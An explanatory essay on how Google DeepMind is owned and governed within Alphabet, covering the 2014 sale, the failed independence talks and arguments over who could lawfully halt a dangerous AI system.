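# Parent companies and the safety governance of their AI laboratories: DeepMind and Google

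## DeepMind, Google and Alphabet: who owns whom

Google DeepMind is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, the American company that owns Google. It develops the Gemini models used in Google's products. Its earlier work includes AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The laboratory began as DeepMind, a London start-up whose founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. They thought early on that such a system could be dangerous. Google bought the start-up in 2014, and for years afterwards its leaders tried but failed to win legal independence from Google.

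Their failure relates to a wider problem in AI safety governance, meaning the rules, bodies and people that decide whether a system is safe enough to build, use or release. A laboratory can have careful staff and sensible rules and still belong to a company that earns money from what the laboratory makes. If the staff judged a system too dangerous to continue with and the owner disagreed, which side had to give way would depend a good deal on who owns what.

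### The sale of 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in September 2010. Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had earlier made commercial video games. Legg, a machine learning researcher from New Zealand, had met Hassabis at University College London. Suleyman came from policy and charity work. By the time Google bought it, the company had strong researchers and a system that had learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, but almost no commercial products.

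Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014. Press reports of the price range from $400 million to $650 million; Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google’s DeepMind*, gives the lower figure. The sale gave DeepMind a rich parent. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, points out that this is still an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which have to keep raising money from outside.

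The founders were uneasy about selling because of their goal of building AGI. If AGI is possible, whoever controls the first such system gains an advantage over every competitor, and perhaps over governments. A company under pressure from rivals and shareholders might also deploy the system before anyone knew how to control it. So the founders did not want a single company to own AGI, and they asked for safety conditions as part of the sale. The commercial temptation remains. A former DeepMind engineer described AGI to Smith as "perhaps the world's most profitable product ever".

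According to Companies House, the British register of companies, all six of DeepMind's directors left its board on 24 January 2014, two days before Google announced the acquisition. They were the three founders and three others, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who has funded much research into the dangers of AI. Their replacements, appointed the same day, included Kenneth Yi, an attorney whose listed address is Google's headquarters in California. None of the founders had returned to the board by November 2025.

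### The chain of ownership

A parent company owns another company, called a subsidiary, usually by holding all or most of its voting shares. The subsidiary is a separate legal entity with its own directors, but the parent can normally replace those directors.

Google was DeepMind's parent in 2014. In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new holding company, Alphabet, and became its wholly owned subsidiary. Another layer was added in 2019. Companies House listed Alphabet as the company with control over DeepMind until November 2019, and has since listed DeepMind Holdings Limited, a British company with the right to appoint and remove DeepMind's directors. DeepMind Holdings does not provide independent oversight. In February 2025 Companies House listed its two directors as a regional controller in Dublin and Kenneth Yi.

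From top to bottom, the chain now runs like this:

- Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of the votes in Alphabet Inc.
- Alphabet owns all of Google LLC.
- Google LLC is an intermediate parent, standing between Alphabet and the British companies.
- DeepMind Holdings Limited owns DeepMind Technologies Limited, the company founded in 2010.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and Google wanted its researchers to work on one competing model. Smith writes that DeepMind had operated "largely independently" until shortly before the merger, with Google's money and computers and the freedom to choose long-range research.

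The merger created Google DeepMind, a management unit with a head, a budget and staff from both of the old groups, but it did not dissolve DeepMind Technologies Limited, a legal entity that can sign contracts and be sued. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that the change "had no impact on the operations of the company". The company was still filing in its own name in July 2026, when it published the supplier payment statistics that British law requires of large firms (DeepMind's *Published reports*, 2026).

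### What is inside the company

DeepMind is still a separate company, but the accounts make it hard to believe that its board could refuse to go along with something dangerous.

The board's two members are Yi and Valentine Bohan, a business executive at Google's Dublin address. Large groups commonly fill the boards of their subsidiaries with lawyers and finance staff, but this means that nobody who runs the research holds a director's legal powers. The directors report that they delegate operational decisions to management, and that the information management passes to the Alphabet board is then shared with them.

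DeepMind also has no money of its own in any useful sense. Its turnover in 2024 was £1,325 million, down from £1,527 million the year before, and it describes this income as payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development. In 2023 Smith still mentioned some outside contracts, such as one with Britain's National Health Service, but in the latest accounts the group is in effect the only customer. DeepMind made a profit of £174 million, but this does not show that the laboratory could support itself. It charges its sister companies a fee with a margin built in, so its profit depends on what Alphabet's companies agree to pay each other.

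The balance sheet is stranger still for a leading AI laboratory:

- DeepMind has no direct employees. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce and charged it £1,012 million for staff and related costs in 2024.
- Its physical assets had a book value of £176,000, all of it furniture and fittings. The computer equipment on its books cost £709,000 when new and now counts for nothing. The chips that train Gemini plainly belong to some other part of the group.
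- Of its £687 million in total assets, £459 million was money that other Alphabet companies owed it, partly through a shared cash pool.
- Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially, for at least twelve months from the approval of the accounts.

DeepMind Holdings owns all of DeepMind's share capital, which is one ordinary share with a face value of a hundredth of a penny. Company law determines what a sole shareholder may do, but DeepMind also clearly depends on other companies in practice. If its two directors voted to stop a training run, they would be giving orders about other companies' staff and machines.

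### Who controls Alphabet

Alphabet is a public company, but its *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) shows that two shareholders, Page and Brin, can together outvote all the others. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten, and a Class C share none. On 6 April 2026 Page and Brin owned 89.4 per cent of the Class B shares, which gave them 52.7 per cent of the total vote.

Alphabet has since issued new shares, partly to pay for AI infrastructure, which has slightly diluted Page and Brin's voting power. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 5,868 million Class A and 835 million Class B shares on 15 July 2026. At ten votes each, the Class B shares carried 8,350 million of the 14,218 million votes, or 58.7 per cent. If Page and Brin still owned the same fraction of the Class B shares, they had about 52.5 per cent of all votes. Their Class B shares make up only about 6 per cent of all Alphabet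 shares. Alphabet would have to issue roughly 700 million more Class A shares, an increase of about 12 per cent, before their share of the votes fell below half.

The common argument that a listed company must press on because its shareholders will insist applies only weakly to Alphabet, where the other shareholders cannot elect or remove a director against the joint wishes of Page and Brin. The two founders are therefore unusually well placed to back a costly halt if they want to, but no other investor could outvote them if they chose to overrule one.

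Page and Brin's control is temporary. Class B shares turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them. The lawyer Elliot Lutzker, who examined Alphabet's charter for Fortune (2019), concluded that the same happens when the owner dies, so heirs cannot inherit the extra votes. Any assurance that rests on Page's or Brin's personal goodwill will therefore end at some unknown date.

### The people in charge

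Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board, but Sundar Pichai runs the company day to day as chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten candidates for the board: Page, Brin, Pichai and seven people whom Alphabet classes as independent. None came from DeepMind. Pichai also has a personal stake in Alphabet's commercial success. His March 2026 share award includes units with a target value of $126 million, and their payout depends on how Alphabet's return to shareholders ranks among large American companies.

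Hassabis led the laboratory from its founding until August 2026, then became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Newspapers now call Kavukcuoglu the DeepMind chief, as in Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), while older articles use similar titles for Hassabis. Legg stayed on as a senior scientist after the sale. Suleyman moved to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019, later left the company, and joined Microsoft in 2024.

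Two lawyers also matter. David Drummond was Google's chief legal officer when it bought DeepMind, and then Alphabet's until early 2020, including most of the period when DeepMind sought independence. Kent Walker is now chief legal officer and president of global affairs, the division that deals with governments and public policy, and has handled legal matters for the group for two decades, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief’s Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026).

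### Advising, delaying, forbidding and leaving

Those who argue about whether DeepMind's people can "control" what Google does with their work tend to conflate four different powers. The differences are clearest for a halt, meaning an order to stop the training, internal use or release of an AI system, or to withdraw it after release.

An advisory panel can recommend a halt, but it can't force the company to comply. It can still have influence, because its members may be persuasive and the company may not want the public to learn that it ignored their advice.

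A safety team has some influence over a launch if its tests must finish first. While the launch waits, new evidence may arrive or senior people may start to pay attention. In a close race with competitors, a delay of a few weeks may also matter enough to the company to give the team some bargaining power. This influence lasts only until the tests are done or somebody with more authority waives them.

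A veto is the right to block a decision without being lawfully overridden, and a power to delay is easily mistaken for one. Suppose Kavukcuoglu orders a halt to a training run and the engineers stop it that afternoon. If Pichai, to whom Kavukcuoglu reports, can order the run to resume the next morning, then Kavukcuoglu only had the power to delay it by a night. The engineers' initial obedience is therefore weak evidence that he holds a veto. Stronger evidence would be whether the halt stands after the owner has objected.

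Individual researchers can still resign, and the threat of resignation may influence an owner who cannot easily replace them. But the models and chips would stay behind, as would colleagues who are less worried. A whole laboratory could leave through a spin-out, in which a unit separates from its parent and becomes a company with its own board. It might then take its work along, but DeepMind would need Alphabet's consent for a spin-out because Alphabet's companies own its only share, employ its staff and pay its bills.

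Safety staff at Google DeepMind can advise and resign, but it is unclear whether they, or any body created to support them, could keep a dangerous system halted after Alphabet, which has commercial reasons to continue, had decided to run it. If they can only delay it, it matters how long the delay could last and who could end it.

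## The case for independence, and DeepMind's attempt to win it

DeepMind's founders wanted more than the power to delay. From the sale in 2014 until the spring of 2021, they looked for a legal arrangement that would keep AGI out of Google's sole control, regardless of what Google's managers later wanted. The argument for independence helps explain why they pursued this even though, for most of that time, Google was paying their bills and largely leaving them alone.

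### The founders' argument

At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI may be catastrophic.
2. An owner that answers to shareholders will tend to favour deployment.
3. The goodwill of the owner's managers is not a safeguard, because people change their minds and companies change their managers.
4. So the restraint on the owner must be a legal one, which does not depend on trust.

Even a modest chance that AGI would cause permanent harm is reason for concern, because nobody could learn from the mistake and do better next time. Sebastian Mallaby, who presented *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of Hassabis, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* in 2026, described two main ways a catastrophe could happen. Bad actors might use a powerful system to shut down a country's infrastructure, for example, or the system might itself turn against people.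 Google DeepMind still takes the possibility seriously. In April 2025 its researchers published a long paper warning that AGI could arrive by 2030 and could "permanently destroy humanity", according to Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*.

Hal Hodson was more sceptical in *DeepMind and Google* (2019). Hodson thought that predictions of runaway growth in machine intelligence rested on untested assumptions, and found researchers at DeepMind and Google who doubted that training programs on games would ever lead to AGI. Their doubts were mostly about DeepMind's method at the time. The whole prospect of AGI was also easier to dismiss in 2019 than it is now.

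The premise about shareholders is less secure. Google wanted a return on its money. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) describes how Google covered DeepMind's large losses and pressed it to commercialise its research, with results such as better battery life on Android phones. But commercial interest does not always favour release. Parmy Olson, who broke the story of the failed talks in the Wall Street Journal and later wrote a book about DeepMind and OpenAI, told the podcast Keen On America in 2024 that Google had developed language models before ChatGPT and held them back, partly because people might use a chatbot instead of its search engine and partly because a chatbot might say toxic things and damage the company's reputation.

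This leaves a weaker version of the premise, which is that an owner will do what its business needs, and nobody can count on the business needing caution. Once OpenAI had released ChatGPT, Google had much less to gain by waiting. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he went to see Hassabis at the time and heard him say "this is war". The remark is slightly awkward for the founders' argument because it came from the head of the laboratory, not its owner, and a rival's product would put pressure on an independent laboratory too.

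The point about changing managers has held up best. In 2019 Hodson called Larry Page a sympathiser at the highest level of Alphabet and the nearest thing Hassabis had to a boss. Page's father had studied neural networks, and by Olson's account Page gave DeepMind considerable independence because he trusted what Hassabis was doing. Page stepped down as chief executive at the end of 2019, and Hassabis lost his link to the top of the company. *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, makes the related complaint that Page and Brin saw more clearly than Pichai where AI was heading but were too little involved in running Google to balance his focus on the near term.

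The same reasoning applies to DeepMind's own managers. Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory day to day, so relying on his good intentions would have had the same weakness as relying on Page's. This may be why the founders asked for outsiders on their board instead of simply asking for control.

If all this is right, there is good reason to want a legal restraint. A promise that rests on goodwill works only while the owner agrees with it, and during that time it is hardly needed. The founders worried that Google might one day disagree. Somebody would then need to be able to go to court, or to cast a vote that Google could not override.

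The argument shows that a legal restraint is necessary, but not that one would be enough. Training advanced systems takes a lot of money and computing power, and whoever supplies them can ask for something in return. OpenAI began as a nonprofit for reasons much like those of DeepMind's founders, and Olson argues that the cost of building AGI pushed both laboratories to turn to large technology companies.

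### Whose memories these are

The fullest account of what happened next is in Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and had spoken to about a hundred other people inside and outside DeepMind. Hassabis could read and comment on the text, but Mallaby had not promised to change anything. Hassabis disliked the chapter about the attempts to leave Google, which is mildly reassuring, since a subject with control over the book would probably have cut it.

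The account still relies heavily on the memories of the side that lost the dispute. Mallaby openly admires Hassabis, though he also thinks people have badly underestimated Pichai. The account's dates and sums of money are probably more reliable than what it implies about Google's motives.

Two other reporters, Hodson and Olson, covered the same events. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of whom would not be named, and Hassabis refused repeated requests for an interview. Olson's 2021 report also relied on unnamed people. Speaking from memory in an interview with Keen On America three years later, she put the sale in 2015, a year late, and was not sure whether the talks had ended in 2020 or 2021. Her newspaper report is therefore the better guide to dates. The three reporters may have interviewed some of the same people, so their agreement on a point is weaker confirmation than it would be if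 their sources were separate.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

The founders had the most bargaining power before they signed. They did face some pressure to sell. Olson says large technology companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times what it could pay. Hodson thought the pressure was milder, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to fund research by designing games. In either case, several rich buyers wanted the company, and the founders could choose between them.

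According to Olson, Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind, but Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an ethics board whose independent members would have legal control of AGI. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board. If this account is complete, DeepMind's owners gave up about $150 million to get this safety condition.

Mallaby gave the Council on Foreign Relations a different reason for the choice. Hassabis went to dinner at Zuckerberg's house, partly to hurry Google along. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, but when Hassabis brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, he was just as enthusiastic about those. Hassabis concluded that AI was nothing special to Zuckerberg. Both accounts may be true, but the second makes it harder to say how much the founders gave up to get the board.

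Google agreed to two safety conditions. It would set up a board to oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's technology, and it would keep that technology out of military use. DeepMind would also stay in London and operate as a separate entity.

Hodson made the strongest claim about the board's formal power. A person familiar with the sale described a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that senior barristers in London had drafted and both companies had signed. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board. The same person said this gave DeepMind "solid legal backing" to keep control of its most dangerous work. A second source said all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement.

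There probably was such a contract. Hodson's source knew its name and who had drafted it, DeepMind declined to comment rather than deny the story, and Olson also describes a board with legal control of AGI as a condition of the sale. The claim about the contract's strength is much harder to believe. It rests on one unnamed person's account, and neither company has published the text. The founders' behaviour also counts against it, because they would have had little reason to spend the next six years asking for a right that Google could not undo if they already had one.

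The trigger is also a problem, because a board that controls AGI "whenever" it arrives has no authority until somebody decides that it has arrived. People disagree about what counts as AGI, and a company with a profitable system would have a strong incentive to say that the system did not qualify. A laboratory could therefore build a long series of increasingly dangerous systems without the board ever gaining authority over any of them.

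Later coverage made the agreement sound even stronger. The Verge wrote in 2021 that the board was said to hold "ownership" of any AGI DeepMind created, but Hodson had mentioned only control.

According to Mallaby, the safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Olson says that the ethics board "never actually happened". Both can be true if the board met once but never became a working body that exercised any powers. Hodson's report that the founders sat on the board is also consistent with this, since they could have been members even if it did nothing.

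The choice of venue points to a difficulty with outside members. People who know enough about AI to oversee a leading laboratory, and care enough to do it, may well plan to start their own. Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind and had tried to buy it. By the end of 2015 he and Sam Altman had founded OpenAI, in part because Musk did not want Google to have sole control of AGI.

### Project Mario and the first term sheet

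In 2015 Google's reorganisation into Alphabet gave the founders a new chance to seek independence. Alphabet was to hold separate businesses that it called bets, such as the self-driving car company Waymo and the life sciences company Verily. Olson says Google told the founders DeepMind could become one too. DeepMind's code name for the talks that followed was Project Mario.

A bet has its own chief executive and budget, but Alphabet still controls it. The founders wanted more independence. According to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, the options they proposed included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. Mallaby describes their proposal for the board, which became known as 3-3-3 because it would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Neither company could have outvoted the other without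 the support of some independents.

In 2016 the two sides got as far as a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the full contracts. In November, Drummond reversed his position. He was Google's top lawyer when it bought DeepMind two years earlier, so he knew what it had promised then.

Term sheets are not normally binding on their main points. They show whether a deal is worth the cost of drafting, and either side can usually walk away. So the founders had an outline of the board they wanted, but nothing they could ask a court to enforce. Until they had a legal restraint, they had to rely on the goodwill of Alphabet's executives, which they had been negotiating to avoid.

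### The plan to walk out

DeepMind's leaders responded with a plan to raise $5 billion from outside investors and leave Google. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, pledged $1 billion.

Five billion dollars would have covered DeepMind's losses for between seven and eight years at the 2019 rate. The company lost £282 million in 2017, according to Hodson, and £477 million, or about $660 million, in 2019, according to The Verge. But Hoffman's pledge covered only a fifth of the five billion, and a new company might have had to buy computing power that DeepMind was getting from Google. Hassabis had raised the same problem when Musk tried to buy DeepMind, pointing out that Musk had no serious computing power, Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations.

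The plan had legal weaknesses as well:

- **Employment terms.** Each researcher would have had to resign individually. Senior staff in technology companies commonly have long notice periods and clauses that restrict them from joining a competitor or recruiting their colleagues. DeepMind's founders and early employees also had money at stake. In 2019 Hodson reported that they were only then approaching the point at which they could leave with their full payment from the sale. For Hassabis this was probably worth about £100 million.
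- **Intellectual property.** Under British law an employer normally owns the inventions and software that its employees produce as part of their jobs. The researchers could have taken their skills and anything that DeepMind had published. They would have had to leave the code and the trained models, and then rebuild them without copying.
- **Litigation.** Alphabet could have sued, and the founders had a fresh example in front of them. In February 2017 Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets that it accused a departing engineer of taking. Even a weak lawsuit can frighten investors and hold up a young company for a year or more.

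Money may have tied the founders to Google for longer than they expected. A source close to DeepMind told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' payments by two years. They were originally due about five years after the sale, so the new date would have been about 2021, when the talks ended. Hodson's report doesn't show that the delay and the end of the talks were connected, but the delay does mean that for nearly the whole negotiation the founders stood to lose a fortune if they carried out their threat.

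Google kept talking because most of what it had bought in 2014 was people, and it could not force them to stay. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and thought that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. Losing even one leading scientist could hurt. When Ilya Sutskever left Google for OpenAI at the end of 2015, people at DeepMind tried hard to prevent it, according to Mallaby's talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. If Hassabis had led a walk-out, Google might have lost dozens of such people at once, and publicly.

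Google still seems to think this way. When its chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues decided in 2026 to leave and start their own company, Google agreed to invest in it, Axios reported.

A threat to leave can start a negotiation more easily than it can finish one. Google could keep the researchers without granting independence, as long as independence still looked possible, and it could easily keep up that impression with a friendly draft or a new round of talks. Google may not have planned it this way, and its executives may have disagreed among themselves. But the founders could not set a deadline unless they were really prepared to leave.

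It is also unclear how much a walk-out would have improved safety. Google could have continued DeepMind's existing work and its own research at Google Brain. The founders' new laboratory would have operated under better rules, but it would also have added a competitor to the race to build AGI.

### A company without shareholders

DeepMind's leaders meanwhile settled on a legal form for an independent DeepMind: a company limited by guarantee, which charities and clubs in Britain often use. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members who promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if it fails. The founders called their version a global interest company. A charter would bind it to its purpose, and it would pay no dividends.

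This design addresses the premise about commercial pressure, because without shares or dividends, no investor gains from a rushed release. Control would still depend on who the members were, since the members of such a company can normally appoint and remove its directors, much as shareholders can in an ordinary company. The change would have meant very little if Alphabet had been the only member, but it could have meant a great deal if the members had been independent people.

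In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told the staff that the company was going to separate from Google. Olson described what is probably the same event to Keen On America, saying that DeepMind flew its entire staff to Scotland for a retreat and announced the plan there. She calls the new form a "general interest corporation", possibly misremembering the similar term that Mallaby gives. The founders wanted former political leaders on the board and were approaching people like Al Gore and Barack Obama. She says the staff loved the idea.

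Ten days after the founders told several hundred people about a deal they had not yet closed, Google redrafted the terms. The announcement might have been meant to make it harder for Google to back out, since Google would now have to disappoint the whole laboratory and not just its leaders. If so, it did not work for long. It may even have weakened the founders' position, because they too would now be embarrassed to admit that there was no deal.

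The choice of candidates for the board also suggests what kind of restraint the founders had in mind. A former president has no special ability to judge whether a training run is dangerous, but overruling one in public would hurt any company. A board like that would therefore have had some influence even if its legal powers turned out to be weak, provided Google cared what the public thought.

### Fifteen billion dollars on paper

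In 2018 the two sides reached a second term sheet, under which Google would give the independent company $15 billion over ten years. Olson found the same figure while reporting for her own book, and told Keen On America that Google had signed the document. The term sheet is therefore one of the better-supported facts in the story, and it suggests that Google took independence seriously at least for a time.

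The proposed funding of $1.5 billion a year was generous by the standards of the time, and more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. But Google would have paid it in instalments. If the final contracts had let Google suspend payment in a dispute, it could have cut off funding to a lab that wanted to be independent of it. An unconditional, binding commitment would have been much safer, but a term sheet would not normally create one.

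The $15 billion also looks small in hindsight. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that leaked OpenAI documents seemed to show the company needing $660 billion between 2026 and 2030. An independent DeepMind that wanted to stay at the frontier would have needed far more than $15 billion well before the ten years were up. It would have had to return to Google or find another rich backer, and either could have asked for changes to the charter. If the founders had instead chosen to fall behind and concentrate on science and safety, their board would have overseen a laboratory that was no longer building the most dangerous systems.

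In 2018, the same year that it agreed on paper to let DeepMind become independent, Google moved to take over one of the laboratory's divisions. It announced in November that it would absorb DeepMind's health division into a new unit called Google Health. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to records that Hodson cites. Two years earlier Suleyman, who led the division, had promised that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind replied that no contracts had moved yet and that none would without the hospitals' consent.

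By early 2020 Page, Drummond and Suleyman had also left the posts they held when the two sides drew up the second term sheet. The founders had wanted a contract to protect them from this kind of turnover, but it came before they had one. The departures do not prove that new managers killed the deal, especially as Drummond had already reversed course once.

### The end of the talks

Olson says that Google's executives told Hassabis during the Covid pandemic that they would not let DeepMind spin out and would tie it more closely to Google. She did not know which executive told him but assumed it was Pichai. In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure had ended. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 21 May, and Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the main passages. Google's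 stated reason for refusing was the amount of money it had put into DeepMind.

The Journal described one long negotiation that Google called off in the spring of 2021, while Mallaby describes a series of near-agreements between 2015 and 2018, each of which Google reopened or abandoned. These accounts are compatible because the deal could have lost any realistic chance before the staff heard it was over. The Journal's April date is the date of the video call. Google must have decided earlier, and Olson's reference to the pandemic would allow for a gap of up to a year. The deal may have been failing for longer than that, since nobody had turned the 2018 term sheet into a contract.

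The details match too. The Journal's sources said that the founders had sought "a legal structure used by nonprofit groups", which is a fair description of a company limited by guarantee. The sources gave the same reason the founders had given in 2014, that no single company should control such powerful AI. The Journal did not mention the $15 billion or the plan to walk out. Those came to light later, so readers of the 2021 coverage alone could easily have thought that DeepMind had only asked for independence and Google had refused.

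On the same call, Hassabis told the staff that they would instead get an ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, to review DeepMind's research and its uses. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board, according to The Verge. Nobody explained what had happened to the board Google had promised in 2014.

The council might have been useful. Senior executives have the authority to stop a product, which a panel of outsiders may lack, and they can easily see confidential information. But the council could not provide the independent check the founders had wanted, because Google's own executives would make its decisions. The founders had asked for a board on which Alphabet would hold three of nine seats, so that somebody could refuse when Google wanted to go ahead.

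DeepMind tried to present the result in a positive light. A spokesperson told The Verge that it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years and was proud to be working with "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support. The spokesperson presumably meant the freedom to choose projects and run the laboratory from London. Google had allowed DeepMind that freedom since 2014, but no independent board or charter protected it, and two years after the statement Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain.

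## Three opposing views: the owner decides, insiders persuade, outsiders compel

Google's refusal was a loss for safety only if an independent DeepMind would have handled AGI better than Google will. The founders believed in 2014 that it would. Google's leaders did not, and Hassabis, one of the founders, has since come to doubt it. Some critics of the industry think the negotiation addressed the wrong question, because neither Google nor DeepMind should have the final say over a technology that could hurt people everywhere.

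Three views oppose the case for independence. Some people think the owner should decide whether to stop a dangerous system. Others hope that careful people inside the company can persuade the owner, or that outsiders with legal power can compel it.

### The owner decides

When Google ended the talks, it cited the money it had put into DeepMind. By Mallaby's account, Pichai had a better reason, which was that AI was central to search and cloud computing. DeepMind's people were developing the technology that both would soon run on, so Alphabet could not let them go as easily as it could spin out Waymo, which had no bearing on how Google's search engine works. From Pichai's position, the 2018 term sheet meant paying $15 billion to a company that might one day refuse to supply Google.

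This has held up well as a business judgement. Google could order DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain because it owned both. The board of an independent DeepMind could have refused or demanded payment.

Pichai's argument was weaker at the time than it is now. Researchers at Google Brain had helped to invent the transformer, the design that today's language models use, so Google would still have had plenty of AI without DeepMind. The two companies could also have agreed to give Google all of DeepMind's ordinary technology and let the board control only the dangerous part. That division looked workable when DeepMind was building programs to play Go. It makes less sense now that Gemini is both Google's main AI product and its most likely route to AGI, because a board with the power to halt Gemini could halt a large part of Google's business.

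Brin objected specifically to outside board members, arguing that they would use a panel for their own ends. He had a point, since Musk had hosted DeepMind's safety board only months before co-founding OpenAI. Google's own outside council, ATEAC, lasted nine days in 2019. But everyone on such a board would have had their own ends. Alphabet's executives earn more when its shares do well, and DeepMind's founders wanted to be the people who built AGI. Brin's objection is a good reason to choose outsiders carefully and make them declare their interests, but not to leave the decision to executives whose interest is larger and known in advance.

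A more general argument for the owner is that whoever pays for a system, and is liable when it does harm, should choose what happens to it. A single owner is also easier to hold responsible than a nine-seat board, whose members can each blame the other eight. Outsiders would probably block too much, because a member loses very little by wrongly blocking a valuable medical system but loses their reputation by approving a disaster. The owner can also weigh the test results against the budget and competitors' progress, which a panel that meets a few times a year will struggle to do.

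Zuckerberg, who would not accept DeepMind's ethics board in 2014, still wants to make his own decisions. *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when other laboratory leaders pushed for companies to pace AI development together, he refused, citing liability and competition. Plaintiffs now make the same argument in an antitrust suit against four of Meta's rivals. The legal worry is serious because competitors who agree to hold back a product may be running a cartel, even if their motives are good, while an owner who halts alone avoids the problem.

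But the owner does not bear most of the harm. If an AI system helps somebody release a dangerous virus, most of the victims will own no Alphabet shares and will never have agreed to the risk. Liability only partly corrects for this, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and so can ignore any damage beyond that. Courts also act after the event, which does not help if the harm is permanent.

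Page, Brin and Pichai would presumably not destroy the world knowingly, since they live in it too, but they are more likely to face a risk whose size is disputed. If the safety team puts the chance of a serious accident at one in fifty, the product team puts it at one in five thousand, and a competitor is about to release something similar, the owner has a strong motive to believe the product team. Owners do hold products back. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, mentions a Bloomberg report that Google had postponed its flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro that summer, but the reason was the model's performance on some coding tests.

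A better reply is that the objection does not favour DeepMind either. Its staff would not bear most of the harm, and people who have spent their careers trying to build AGI have their own reasons to continue. If the people at risk should have a say, only the three independent seats on the 3-3-3 board did anything to give them one.

### Insiders persuade

Hassabis no longer thinks that a board would have kept AGI safe. In Mallaby's biography, he argues that a board might fail at the decisive moment, and that rules written years ahead set the wrong limits. He also thinks that bargaining over distrust destroys trust. He believes that taking part in Google's decisions gives him real influence.

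Hassabis knows more about this than almost anyone, but he has an obvious reason to think well of the arrangement he ended up with. Some of his arguments are stronger than others.

The point about rules is the most convincing. In a conversation at Stanford, Hassabis said that probably his only scientific surprise in fifteen years was how well transformers worked for language (McDowell, 2026). A charter drafted in 2016 might have contained careful rules for agents that learn by playing games, but nothing useful about chatbots that write software. The 2014 agreement, which was to apply only once AGI arrived, had a similar weakness.

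But a board, unlike a rule, can respond to something nobody foresaw, and the founders had asked for a board. Hassabis's case therefore depends on his other argument, that the board might have failed when it mattered. That is possible, since OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within five days. An influential insider may also fail when it matters, because he or she may be ill, outvoted or wrong. Since either can fail, it would be safer to have both.

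Much therefore depends on the claim about trust, which is the only reason Hassabis gives for thinking that DeepMind could not have had both. The claim has some merit. Safety conditions are ordinary terms in a sale and need not offend either side, but continuing to ask for protection against one's owner for six years afterwards is closer to an accusation. Two years after the talks ended, Google put Hassabis in charge of the merged laboratory. It might not have offered him the job during a fight over independence, though it had few other candidates of his standing.

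AlphaFold is the best example of the seat giving Hassabis influence. He told the Stanford audience that its predicted protein structures would have been hugely valuable if kept private, but DeepMind gave them away and Google's executives readily agreed. He doubted that every company would have done the same. Google was generous to agree, but the decision was fairly easy because protein structures were not part of its main business.

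Hassabis had much less influence over the pace of development. McDowell records him saying that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best researchers checking each other's work at every step. AGI might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have brought benefits in the meantime. Instead, he got perhaps "the most ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been. Hassabis ran the laboratory and Pichai listened to him, yet he could not get the conditions he thought were safest. Pichai could not have provided them alone either, since Google does not control its competitors.

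Suleyman, who now heads Microsoft AI, has reached a similar verdict on the attempt to win independence. His public statements in that role are stronger than anything Google has promised about Gemini. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025), he said that Microsoft would not keep developing a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. He called containment and alignment "red lines". A year later he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026) describes this as a call for every company to stop developing models it cannot control.

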